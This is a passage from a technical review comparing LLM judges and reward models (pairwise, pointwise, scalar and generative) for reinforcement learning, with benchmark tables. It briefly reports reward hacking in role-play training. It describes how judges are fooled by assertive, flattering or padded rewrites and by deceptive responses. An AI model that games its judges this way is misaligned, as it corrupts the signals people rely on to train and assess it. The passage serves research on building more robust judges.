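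Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a preference cycle. If these three responses form a group, each has a win rate of one half, so the policy learns nothing from them. In a knockout, the winner depends on which pair is compared first. C wins if the judge starts with A and B, but A wins if it starts with B and C. A cycle can arise without any random error if the judge weighs different qualities in different pairs, for example accuracy in one and clarity in another.

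Random errors produce cycles too. If a judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that three responses form a cycle is p(1 − p). That is 25% for a judge that guesses at random and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time. A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three, so even the better judge would produce about five cycles on average. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues found cycles in the verdicts of real judges. A full round robin reduces the effect of errors because each response's win rate pools seven verdicts, whereas a knockout can eliminate a response after a single mistake.

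### Choosing between equals

A judge that must pick a winner will do so even when it has no real preference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how stable such choices are by giving GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same comparisons 50 times. Each of the 29 tasks had two good responses, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average when they scored them separately.

On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the tasks and reached 56% in one case. It could exceed half because the judges could also declare a tie. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

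Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote helps, but it takes many votes. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. On the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Collecting 11 votes on each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight responses would take 308 calls.

Yagubyan argues that comparison creates false certainty, because the judges chose winners even though their average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. This is convincing for the unstable pairs, but on 14 of the 29 tasks only 2.9% of verdicts departed from the majority, far fewer than coin tosses would produce. With 50 ratings of each response, the standard error of the difference between their averages is only about 0.12 points, so some of the small gaps in the ratings were probably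 consistent too. When both responses score above 9, the gap may be small only because the scale leaves little room for a larger one. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which of the stable preferences were correct.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini chose response A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. However, the study's method specifies a random order of responses in every trial, and response A always came from GPT-4o-mini. If the order was random, the judge may have favoured its own answers. The study is also small and used only two judges, both from one company.

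Showing a judge the two responses in both orders detects whether it always picks the first one. But a judge that picks at random will choose the same winner both times in half of all cases, and those meaningless verdicts pass the check.

### More spread does not mean more information

Developers often favour win rates because win rates vary more than ratings. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a generator of driving videos, states that win rates "span a wider and more discriminative range". The range is usually wider, but a wider range isn't necessarily more discriminative.

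Suppose eight responses have a clear order of quality, and a judge compares every pair, with the same chance p of being right each time. Measured in wins, the true order contributes (2p − 1)²(G² − 1)/12 to the variance, and errors contribute (G − 1)p(1 − p). For a group of eight, this gives:

| Chance that a verdict is right | Typical standard deviation of win rates | Share of variance due to the true order |
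|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 11% |
| 75% | 0.23 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 84% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

Rewards can be widely spread without being accurate. If a judge picks winners at random, the responses' win rates are still more than half as spread out as they would be with a perfect judge. Ratings distributed evenly between 0.8 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of only 0.03, yet they could be in the right order. A wider spread also doesn't produce a larger update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

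As a partial safeguard, the driving-video system counts a win only if the preference model gives a video more than an 85% probability of being the better of the pair. If no pair passed that threshold, every video would have a win rate of zero and the spread would disappear. This safeguard works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

The weighting rule in *MatrixReward* has no such safeguard. It gives more weight to criteria whose win rates vary widely and don't correlate with the others, and random verdicts have both properties. In the poem example, replacing one criterion's verdicts with coin tosses would give it roughly twice the weight of each other criterion, before the fixed importance weights reduce the effect. Shen and colleagues raise a similar concern about an alternative rule that uses only the variation within each criterion, which they consider sensitive to judge noise.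 That rule averaged 61.46, compared with 63.02 for theirs.

Training results also show that reward variance is a poor guide to quality. Li and colleagues tested methods that score each response separately, and measured how much the rewards varied among responses to the same role-play prompt. The method with the highest variance, 0.0137, had the highest rate of reward hacking. The policy trained with it scored 59.6 for quality, below the untrained model's 60.9. Two other methods had nearly identical variances of 0.0061 and 0.0063, but their policies scored 60.0 and 65.7.

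Rewards should be judged mainly by how often they put responses to the same prompt in the right order, because even a judge that picks winners at random can produce widely spread win rates. Li and colleagues checked this during training by comparing the order of the rewards in 480 groups with separate preference rankings, made without access to the rewards. At most checkpoints, their own reward system agreed with those rankings more closely than the alternatives did.

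## Generative reward models and how well they discriminate

A judge that reasons in writing before it answers can check a calculation or notice a missing step, so it might rank more responses correctly. Prompting a judge to reason doesn't reliably achieve this. When Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before scoring, its accuracy fell. Developers have had more success training judges to reason.

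### From a critique to a reward

Suppose a generative judge receives response B, the correct but slightly clumsy explanation of the sky. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to set out its criteria, describe an ideal answer and compare the response with it. The judge might write that an explanation for a ten-year-old should be correct, use everyday words and leave out no steps. It might then note that B is correct and simple but skips a step in explaining how air scatters light. It prints a score from 0 to 10, such as 7.5, between two tags. A short program extracts the score as the reward and ignores the rest of the text, so the critique affects the reward only through the score.

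The score usually fits the critique. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the scores from 2,000 critiques and asked GPT-5 to infer them. Its guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.89. However, a judge that chose a score first and then wrote a critique to justify it would produce the same result.

The training data for such a judge usually records only which of two responses someone preferred, with no example critiques to imitate. Reinforcement learning can train the judge from those preferences alone. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, a program checks which ones favour the preferred response, and GRPO makes those judgements more likely. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason gets the same reward as a sound one.

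Raychev and colleagues used several methods to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare stories, with a larger judge's verdicts as the labels. Before training, the model agreed with the larger judge on 60.0% of pairs. Imitating the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

### DeepSeek-GRM and voting

Liu, Wang and colleagues designed DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria, which they call principles, for each prompt. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions from RewardBench, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% with principles that had already led GPT-4o to the right answer. A judge in ordinary use couldn't select principles that way, because it wouldn't know the right answer. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles, and on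 a test of instruction following, even the selected principles helped by less than two points.

DeepSeek-GRM's training has two stages. First, the model learns to imitate correct judgements, using data that excludes pairs so easy that every sampled judgement was correct. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than all the others and −1 otherwise. A tie for first place therefore gets the same −1 reward as choosing the wrong response, which encourages the model to give distinct scores.

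Voting makes the scores finer still. The judge assesses the same responses k times, writing new principles each time, and a program adds up each response's scores. One score from 1 to 10 can take only ten values, but the sum of 32 scores can take 289. These are average accuracies over four sets of test questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judgement, sampled at random | 67.9% |
| One judgement, with randomness turned off | 69.9% |
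| Sum of 8 judgements | 70.6% |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0% |
| Sum of the best 4 of 8 judgements | 72.0% |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 judgements | 72.8% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the benefit of voting from the first row, a single judgement sampled with randomness, and report a gain of 3.1 points for 32 judgements. But turning off the randomness gains 2.0 points with just one judgement, so voting over 32 adds only 1.1 points to that. Filtering the judgements helps more. The most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM therefore relies on a scalar reward model, which predicts whether each judgement is correct, to decide which ones to count.

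### Pairwise and pointwise judges trained on the same pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise versions of J1 on the same 22,000 pairs, so their comparison is unusually direct. They made the pairs without human labels. For 17,000 prompts from real conversations, the rejected response answers a distorted version of the prompt, and for 5,000 maths problems it gives a wrong answer.

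The pairwise judge is trained on each pair in both orders and is rewarded for naming the better response. The pointwise judge scores the two responses in separate calls and is rewarded if the better one gets the higher score.

A pointwise judge receives one response at a time, so it has no position bias, but it can give two responses the same score. A pairwise judge that must name a winner can't declare a tie, but its verdict may change when the order of the responses is swapped.

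*J1* therefore compares pairwise judges' flips with pointwise judges' ties. Under its measure of consistent accuracy, a pairwise judge is right only if it chooses the better response in both orders, and a pointwise judge is right only if it gives that response a strictly higher score. The table covers 12,700 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for judges. In each pair, one response to a question in maths, science, coding or a similar subject is correct and the other is not. The last column gives half credit for ties and averages the pairwise judges' accuracy over the two orders.

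| Judge | Format | Flips or ties | Consistent accuracy | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Pairwise | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| Llama 8B | Pointwise | 9.4% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| Llama 70B | Pairwise | 21.9% | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 70B | Pointwise | 13.7% | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 32B | Pairwise | 14.5% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 32B | Pointwise | 13.0% | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on both formats | Pairwise | 17.0% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
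| Qwen 32B, trained on both formats | Pointwise | 10.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% |

The pointwise judges have higher consistent accuracy at every size, and Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that they do better by this stricter measure. But the measure counts every flip and tie as an error, and the pairwise judges flip more often than the pointwise judges tie. If flips and ties get half credit instead, the two formats are never more than 1.4 points apart. They seem to identify the better response about equally often, and differ mainly in whether they flip or tie when they fail to.

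In Landesberg's tests, separate ratings tied far more often than those of J1's pointwise judge. One likely reason is that J1's judge learned from pairs to give the better response a higher score, and can score to one decimal place. Another is that a judge can often tell whether an answer is correct without seeing a second one.

The formats differ more on the other half of PPE, 10,200 pairs with human preferences from Chatbot Arena. There the 8B pointwise judge scored the preferred response higher in 54.9% of pairs, while the pairwise judge chose it in 60.3%. For the 70B judges, the figures were 50.6% pointwise and about 66% pairwise.

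Repeated scoring closes most of that gap. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores for each response, the 70B pointwise judge rose from 50.6% to 65.1% on human preferences. On the pairs with a correct answer, it rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the pairwise judge's 72.9% from one comparison. Breaking the single-score ties at random would have given it 71.9%, so about seven points of the ten-point gain come from breaking ties and three from ordering pairs better. Averaging takes 64 calls per pair. Pairwise judges also became more consistent with more samples.

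Training can make a pairwise judge's verdicts more stable too. An untrained Llama 8B changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Training reduced this to about 37%, whether the judge saw each pair in one order or both. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced it further, to 28.7%, with little effect on average accuracy. Raychev and colleagues tried a similar approach using a bonus, but it had no effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct judgement in a group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

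Changing the pairwise judge's output format also had little effect on accuracy. At 8B, accuracy was 59.2% with a verdict alone, 59.7% with two scores and 59.3% with both. The version that printed scores gave the two responses scores that were further apart than the pointwise judge's, but it was only about one percentage point more accurate when the pointwise judge received half credit for ties.

### Does the critique help?

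Writing a critique doesn't always make a reward model discriminate better. On PPE as a whole, DeepSeek's scalar reward model scored 67.5%, while DeepSeek-GRM, built on the same Gemma model and trained on data as similar as the two formats allowed, scored 62.2%. Even with 32 judgements and the filter, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 65.2%. J1-70B scored higher than both models, at 69.6%, but it has more than twice as many parameters and a different base model, so its lead may not be due to the critique.

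DeepSeek's scalar model doesn't win everywhere, though. RMB is another general benchmark for judges.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |

Surprisingly, the scalar model's largest lead is on questions with correct answers, where working through the problem should help most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected more than 40,000 human comparisons and used them to train a scalar model and a generative one that writes a critique before its score. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and ignores style, while JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct.

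| Test | Scalar | Generative | Generative, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.4% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 82.7% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| RM-Bench, code | 66.1% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 75.1% | 78.6% |

On RM-Bench, the generative model's advantage with a single judgement comes entirely from maths and code. However, Wang, Zeng and colleagues built the scalar model on Llama 3.3 70B, while the generative model used a 49-billion-parameter model that could already reason, after they had tried Llama without success. The scalar approach also did better with only part of the data. The best scalar models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, within two points of the best generative models before averaging.

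Song and colleagues controlled for the base model by training several judges from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The scalar judge reached 74.3% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, while the pairwise generative judge reached 84.3% and 71.1%. This is good evidence for the generative approach, at least with a base model that can already reason. A separate test with an 8B judge suggests that the critique contributes only part of the gain. Printing a score without a critique lowered average accuracy on the two benchmarks from 74.0% to 71.6%.

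Raychev and colleagues also found that judges trained to reason were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges trained to answer immediately, at all five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, they trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the others with supervised learning, so the training method could explain some of the difference.

These results fit the idea that a critique helps mainly when the base model already reasons well. DeepSeek-GRM started from Gemma 2, which was not a reasoning model, and the HelpSteer3 method failed with an ordinary Llama. But reasoning ability alone isn't enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, on 300 RewardBench questions, and it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model trained to imitate successful judgements.

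### Scoring one response at a time, learning from pairs

Pairwise judges need a lot of computation when there are many responses to rank. A plain-language summary of *IRPM* gives the example of 100 candidates, which can require nearly 5,000 comparisons (4,950 if the judge compares every pair once). A pointwise judge needs 100 ratings. Song and colleagues developed *IRPM* to train a pointwise judge that still writes critiques, using pairwise labels like those used to train scalar reward models.

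The judge rates each response in a pair separately, several times. In an invented example, it gives the preferred response A scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, which average 7.5, and the rejected response C scores of 6, 7, 5 and 8, which average 6.5. A judgement of A gets a reward of 1 if its score is above C's average and −1 otherwise, so the 8, 7 and 9 get 1 and the 6 gets −1. A judgement of C gets 1 if its score is below A's average and −1 otherwise, so only the 8 gets −1. GRPO then calculates advantages within each set of four judgements.

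Song and colleagues derive the method from the Bradley-Terry model. A generative judge's score varies from run to run, so they define the probability that A beats C as an average over the possible scores:

P(A beats C) = average of sigmoid(score of A − score of C)

They first tried using this quantity directly as the reward, but training collapsed. That reward kept rising as the gap widened, even when the order was already right, so the judge's scores moved towards the extremes. The version in the example gives the same reward for any score on the right side of the other response's average. If annotators called a response "much better", its scores must exceed that average by more than one point to earn the reward.

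The training data left out pairs in which annotators saw at most a slight difference. Including them lowered the 8B judge's accuracy by about two points, probably because those labels are noisier. The judge is therefore not trained directly on close pairs, which are the most likely to receive tied ratings.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same method. Its judge receives fixed criteria and adds one to three of its own for each response. A judgement earns a reward of 1.2 if its score is on the correct side of the other response's average score, or 1.4 if the margin is more than two points. With a flat reward of 1.3, the 8B judge's accuracy collapsed late in training, apparently because keeping the scores further apart earned no extra reward. Rewarding large margins in this way need not conflict with *IRPM*. The reward stops rising once the margin passes two points,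 so the judge gains nothing by pushing its scores to the extremes.

The 32B pointwise judge from *IRPM* nearly matched, on average, the pairwise generative judge trained from the same model on the same data. It scored 77.1% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.7% for the pairwise judge. But it was 4.7 points worse on RM-Bench and 3.5 points better on JudgeBench, where 3.5 points is about a dozen pairs.

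Averaging several ratings helped *IRPM* mostly by breaking ties. With one rating per response, the 32B judge tied on 8.2% of pairs and averaged 77.2% accuracy over four benchmarks. With eight, it tied on 0.47% and averaged 81.4%. These accuracies appear to count ties as errors, since an untrained Llama 8B scored 32.8% on PPE's human preferences, far below chance. If so, tossing a coin for the tied pairs would have raised the single-rating result to about 81.3%, almost the same as with eight.

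*PaTaRM* also measures how much accuracy a judge loses by scoring responses separately. Jian and colleagues trained judges to score that way, then gave them both responses at once without further training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the 8B judge and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the 14B judge, though ties may account for some of the difference.

Jian and colleagues also trained scalar models from the same Qwen3 models and data. The 8B scalar model scored higher on RewardBench (86.3% vs. 84.3%) but much lower on RM-Bench (70.3% vs. 78.7%). They then used the judges for best-of-8 selection, which tests more directly whether a judge can tell apart responses from the same policy. All the scores below are out of 100.

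| Policy and benchmark | Random choice | Scalar 8B | *PaTaRM* 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, InfoBench | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 66.5 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | 57.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, InfoBench | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, IFEval | 78.7 | 80.4 | 79.9 |

The scalar model was barely better than a random choice on two of the three benchmarks when the responses came from Qwen3-4B, despite its lead on RewardBench. The two judges were nearly equal when the responses came from the stronger GPT-4o-mini.

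*IRPM* saves less during training than the example of 100 candidates suggests, because groups are much smaller. Song and colleagues report that, with groups of eight, it needed a quarter as many calls as RRM, a pairwise generative judge. But they had RRM compare each response with four sampled opponents, which takes 32 comparisons, while comparing every pair once takes only 28. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per training step with *IRPM* and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

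### Scalar and generative judges in 2026

Neither scalar nor generative reward models lead on every benchmark. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested both on several recent benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Scalar models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most of the top judges of long responses were scalar models, although generative models did better on its reasoning questions.

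The original RewardBench no longer separates good judges well. The best models score above 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that its preferred maths solutions put the answer in a box while the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a judge could tell them apart without checking the maths. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that early benchmarks consisted mainly of simple classification tasks. In its own test, judges must rank the best response above several alternatives. Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *RewardBench 2* page lists 1,824 questions and 188 tested systems, doesn't consider the benchmark saturated.

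Recent scalar models have also improved. The table compares one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, with generative judges. Its results come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), and the judges' results come from *IRPM* and *J1*. Skywork-Reward-V2 and IRPM 8B are both built on Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
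| *IRPM*, 8B | Generative, pointwise | 85.7% | 77.9% | 70.0% |
| *IRPM*, 32B, average of eight ratings | Generative, pointwise | 91.2% | 84.8% | 77.7% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative, pairwise | 90.9% | 83.9% | 78.4% |
| J1, 32B, trained on both formats | Generative, pairwise | 93.6% | 90.3% | 71.4% |

The 8B scalar model beats the 8B generative one on all three benchmarks, though the judges had different training data and J1's JudgeBench score counts only pairs it got right in both orders. An earlier 8B Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1, scored 72.1% on RM-Bench and 62.9% on JudgeBench, so the new version gained about ten points on each without writing critiques.

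The larger generative judges do better on RM-Bench, and two of the three do better on JudgeBench, but they use far more compute. At 8B, J1 generates about 500 tokens for a comparison and 300 to 400 for a single rating, while a scalar model's score takes about as much compute as generating one token. Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that a single generative judgement uses more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar score, and they consider it much less practical for reinforcement learning. Averaging 32 judgements would use more than 3,200 times as much compute as a scalar score.

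## Which judges are easier to fool with style

A judge can do well on ordinary responses and still overrate a bad one that sounds confident. A direct test is to rewrite a response in a more impressive style without changing its content, and see whether the same judge's verdict changes.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, did this for both ratings and comparisons. They call a trait a distractor feature if it is irrelevant to the criterion in the judge's instructions, and they tested three: an assertive tone, long-winded academic wording, and flattery. In one of their examples, a chatbot had answered a word problem by saying that 15 people boarded a bus. The assertive version calls this indisputable, and the flattering one first thanks the user for an interesting problem. (The right answer is 38, but the rewriting instructions said to leave mistakes alone.)

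### Rewriting the response that lost

Four open-weight judges first assessed pairs of responses from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the response that the judge had ranked lower, and the judge assessed the pair again. If it now preferred the rewritten response, the pair counted as a flip. In comparisons, the judge read each pair in both orders and Tripathi and colleagues combined the results, which should remove most position bias. In the other format, the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the flip rate for ratings, then for comparisons:

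| Judge | Assertive | Long-winded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with about 9% of ratings. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. An assertive tone flipped more comparisons for the 70B Llama than for the 3B one, but the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one.

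The study describes no control in which o3-mini rewrote a response in a neutral style. Some of the flips may therefore come from better writing, or from pairs so close that almost any edit would have changed the verdict. Both possibilities apply to both formats, so they don't by themselves explain why comparisons flipped four times as often.

### When the right verdict is a tie

MT-Bench has no objective measure of quality, so Tripathi and colleagues built a second test from 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to assess only whether a response followed the rules. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all the rules, then versions with each distractor that also followed them, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

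| Share of pairs tied | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 84.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 88.0% |
| Comparisons | 2.4% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.3% |

The comparison judges could have declared a tie but rarely did, and they tended to choose the responses with distractors. The judges in Yagubyan's study also chose winners between nearly equal responses.

Two responses that pass the same programmatic check aren't always equal to a reader, however. One prompt about the Arctic required more than five words in capitals. The original response has nine and the assertive version has 22. Both pass, but a judge might reasonably think the second follows the instruction more emphatically.

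The tie rates for ratings are also puzzling, because Tripathi and colleagues say they used probability-weighted scores, and two weighted means are almost never identical. To get ties on 85% to 93% of pairs, they must have rounded the scores or used the printed ones. If they had kept the decimals, most of these ties would have disappeared, and the ratings might also have shown a small preference for the distractors.

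### Worse responses in a confident tone

A judge does little harm in a single verdict when it uses tone to choose between equally good responses, but preferring a worse response is more serious. Tripathi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, and made assertive versions of them. The 70B Llama and 72B Qwen judges then assessed each one against a plain response that followed every rule.

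Both formats identified the better response when the assertive tone was absent, especially if the worse response broke several rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, most of all when the worse response broke only one or two rules, but barely changed the accuracy of ratings. This is stronger evidence for ratings than the tie rates are, because a judge can't do well on this test by giving every response the same score.

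In their last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench using each format, made the responses of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably under pairwise comparisons, while the bottom three moved less under ratings.

But the ratings, though harder to manipulate, had produced an implausible ranking even before any manipulation. Their bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so they must have placed Alpaca-13B, a small early chatbot, above the far more capable GPT-4.

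### The comparative trap

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that pairwise comparison helps judges on ordinary pairs but hurts them on deceptive ones. The deceptive pairs were the 319 adversarial examples in the LLMBar benchmark. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. For instance, one instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the deceptive one lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields.

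The ordinary pairs in the table are 358 chat examples from RewardBench. On both sets, the ratings are probability-weighted means.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, ratings | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, ratings | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
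| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Ratings did better on the deceptive pairs with every judge, and comparison did better on the ordinary ones. The gap on deceptive pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only two for GPT-4o. (Jeong and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they report its comparison accuracy on the deceptive pairs as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another. The second figure would equal its accuracy with ratings.)

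To see what went wrong, the researchers had a judge explain its comparisons, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the response it chose but gave it too little weight.

Their remedy, PREPAIR, analyses each response before the comparison:

1. The judge reads the first response alone and writes an analysis of it.
2. It does the same for the second response in a separate call.
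3. It then reads both responses and both analyses and chooses a winner.

On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. The average gain over six judges was about 11 points. (The 24% improvement that the paper reports is relative to the original accuracy.)

Analyzing each response in a separate call matters for weaker judges. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of analysis with both responses in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the comparison lowered its accuracy to 31.7%. For GPT-4o, separating the analyses made no difference.

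PREPAIR made two of the four judges slightly less accurate on ordinary responses. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 67.2% to 64.1%, while the other two judges gained less than a point. PREPAIR also needs one extra call to analyze each response, but the judge can reuse that analysis whenever it compares the response with another.

*FairJudge* (2026) tries to solve the problem by training the judge on examples altered in ways that don't affect their meaning, and by rewarding it when its ratings agree with its comparisons. The agreement reward can't remove a bias that affects ratings and comparisons equally, so reducing such a bias depends mostly on the altered examples.

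Comparison is not always easier to fool than absolute scoring. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that adding generic text to raise a response's score worked considerably better against absolute scoring than against comparison.

### Newer judges and shared traits

Stronger judges still have this problem. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings and bullet points. The judges could choose a tie, which was the correct verdict. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge chose one version than the other. The second column comes from similar pairs in which one response was padded to nearly three times the length.

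| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Formatting might make a response easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The study used only comparisons, so it didn't test whether ratings would have reduced the bias. Resistance to one distractor is weak evidence of resistance to another, since Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter responses but strongly preferred markdown.

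A trait can bias a comparison only if the two responses differ in it. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' ratings shift substantially from one language to another, but still usually rank two responses in the same language correctly. The shift affects both responses, so it cancels out. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) paired an English answer with one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was correct. Responses in a GRPO group usually share a language, but they can easily differ in tone, length and formatting.

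### Does a coarse scale explain the difference?

Ratings might resist style simply because they are coarse. Suppose a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, and its rating of a plain response is 5.0 before rounding. An assertive rewrite with the same content raises the unrounded rating to 5.3, and so does a real improvement written in the original tone. After rounding, all three responses get a 5.

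A pairwise comparison would expose both effects. The judge would wrongly prefer the assertive rewrite to the original, and correctly prefer the improved response to the original. If it compared the assertive rewrite with the improved response, the two effects would cancel and it might choose either. Rounding the scores hides the effect of the assertive style, but it also hides the improvement.

Rounding to whole numbers gives only partial protection. If unrounded assessments are spread evenly between whole numbers, an increase of 0.3 raises the printed score by a full point 30% of the time. The assertive rewrite would then beat the original in 30% of pairs and tie in the rest. Over many pairs, its average printed score would still be 0.3 points higher.

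This explanation fits the test with equal quality, where most ratings tied. It may also account for some of the gap between 9% and 35%, since a rewritten response that only ties with its rival doesn't count as a flip. Landesberg's audit showed that ties hide real differences in quality.

But coarse scores can't fully explain these results. In the test with broken rules, the ratings separated good responses from bad ones, so breaking a rule must usually have lowered a score more than the assertive tone raised it. If judges weighed rules and tone the same way in both formats, they should also have preferred the better response in comparisons. Instead, the accuracy of the comparisons fell sharply, which suggests that judges give tone more weight when they compare two responses.

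The results on LLMBar support the same conclusion. Jeong and colleagues used weighted means there, so ratings almost never tied, yet they still did better than comparisons on deceptive pairs. Random error doesn't explain this either. If ratings were simply noisier than comparisons, their accuracy should have been closer to 50%. That was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4's accuracy was further from 50% with ratings (82.8%) than with comparisons (77.7%), as was that of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

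A better explanation is that comparing responses makes the judge more sensitive to both quality and style, and sometimes increases the weight of style more. On ordinary pairs, the better response is often also better written, so the extra weight on style does little harm and may even help, but on deceptive pairs it favours the wrong response.

How a study counts ties can change which format looks better:

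| Test | Form of the ratings | How a tie counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues, equal quality | Apparently rounded | Correct |
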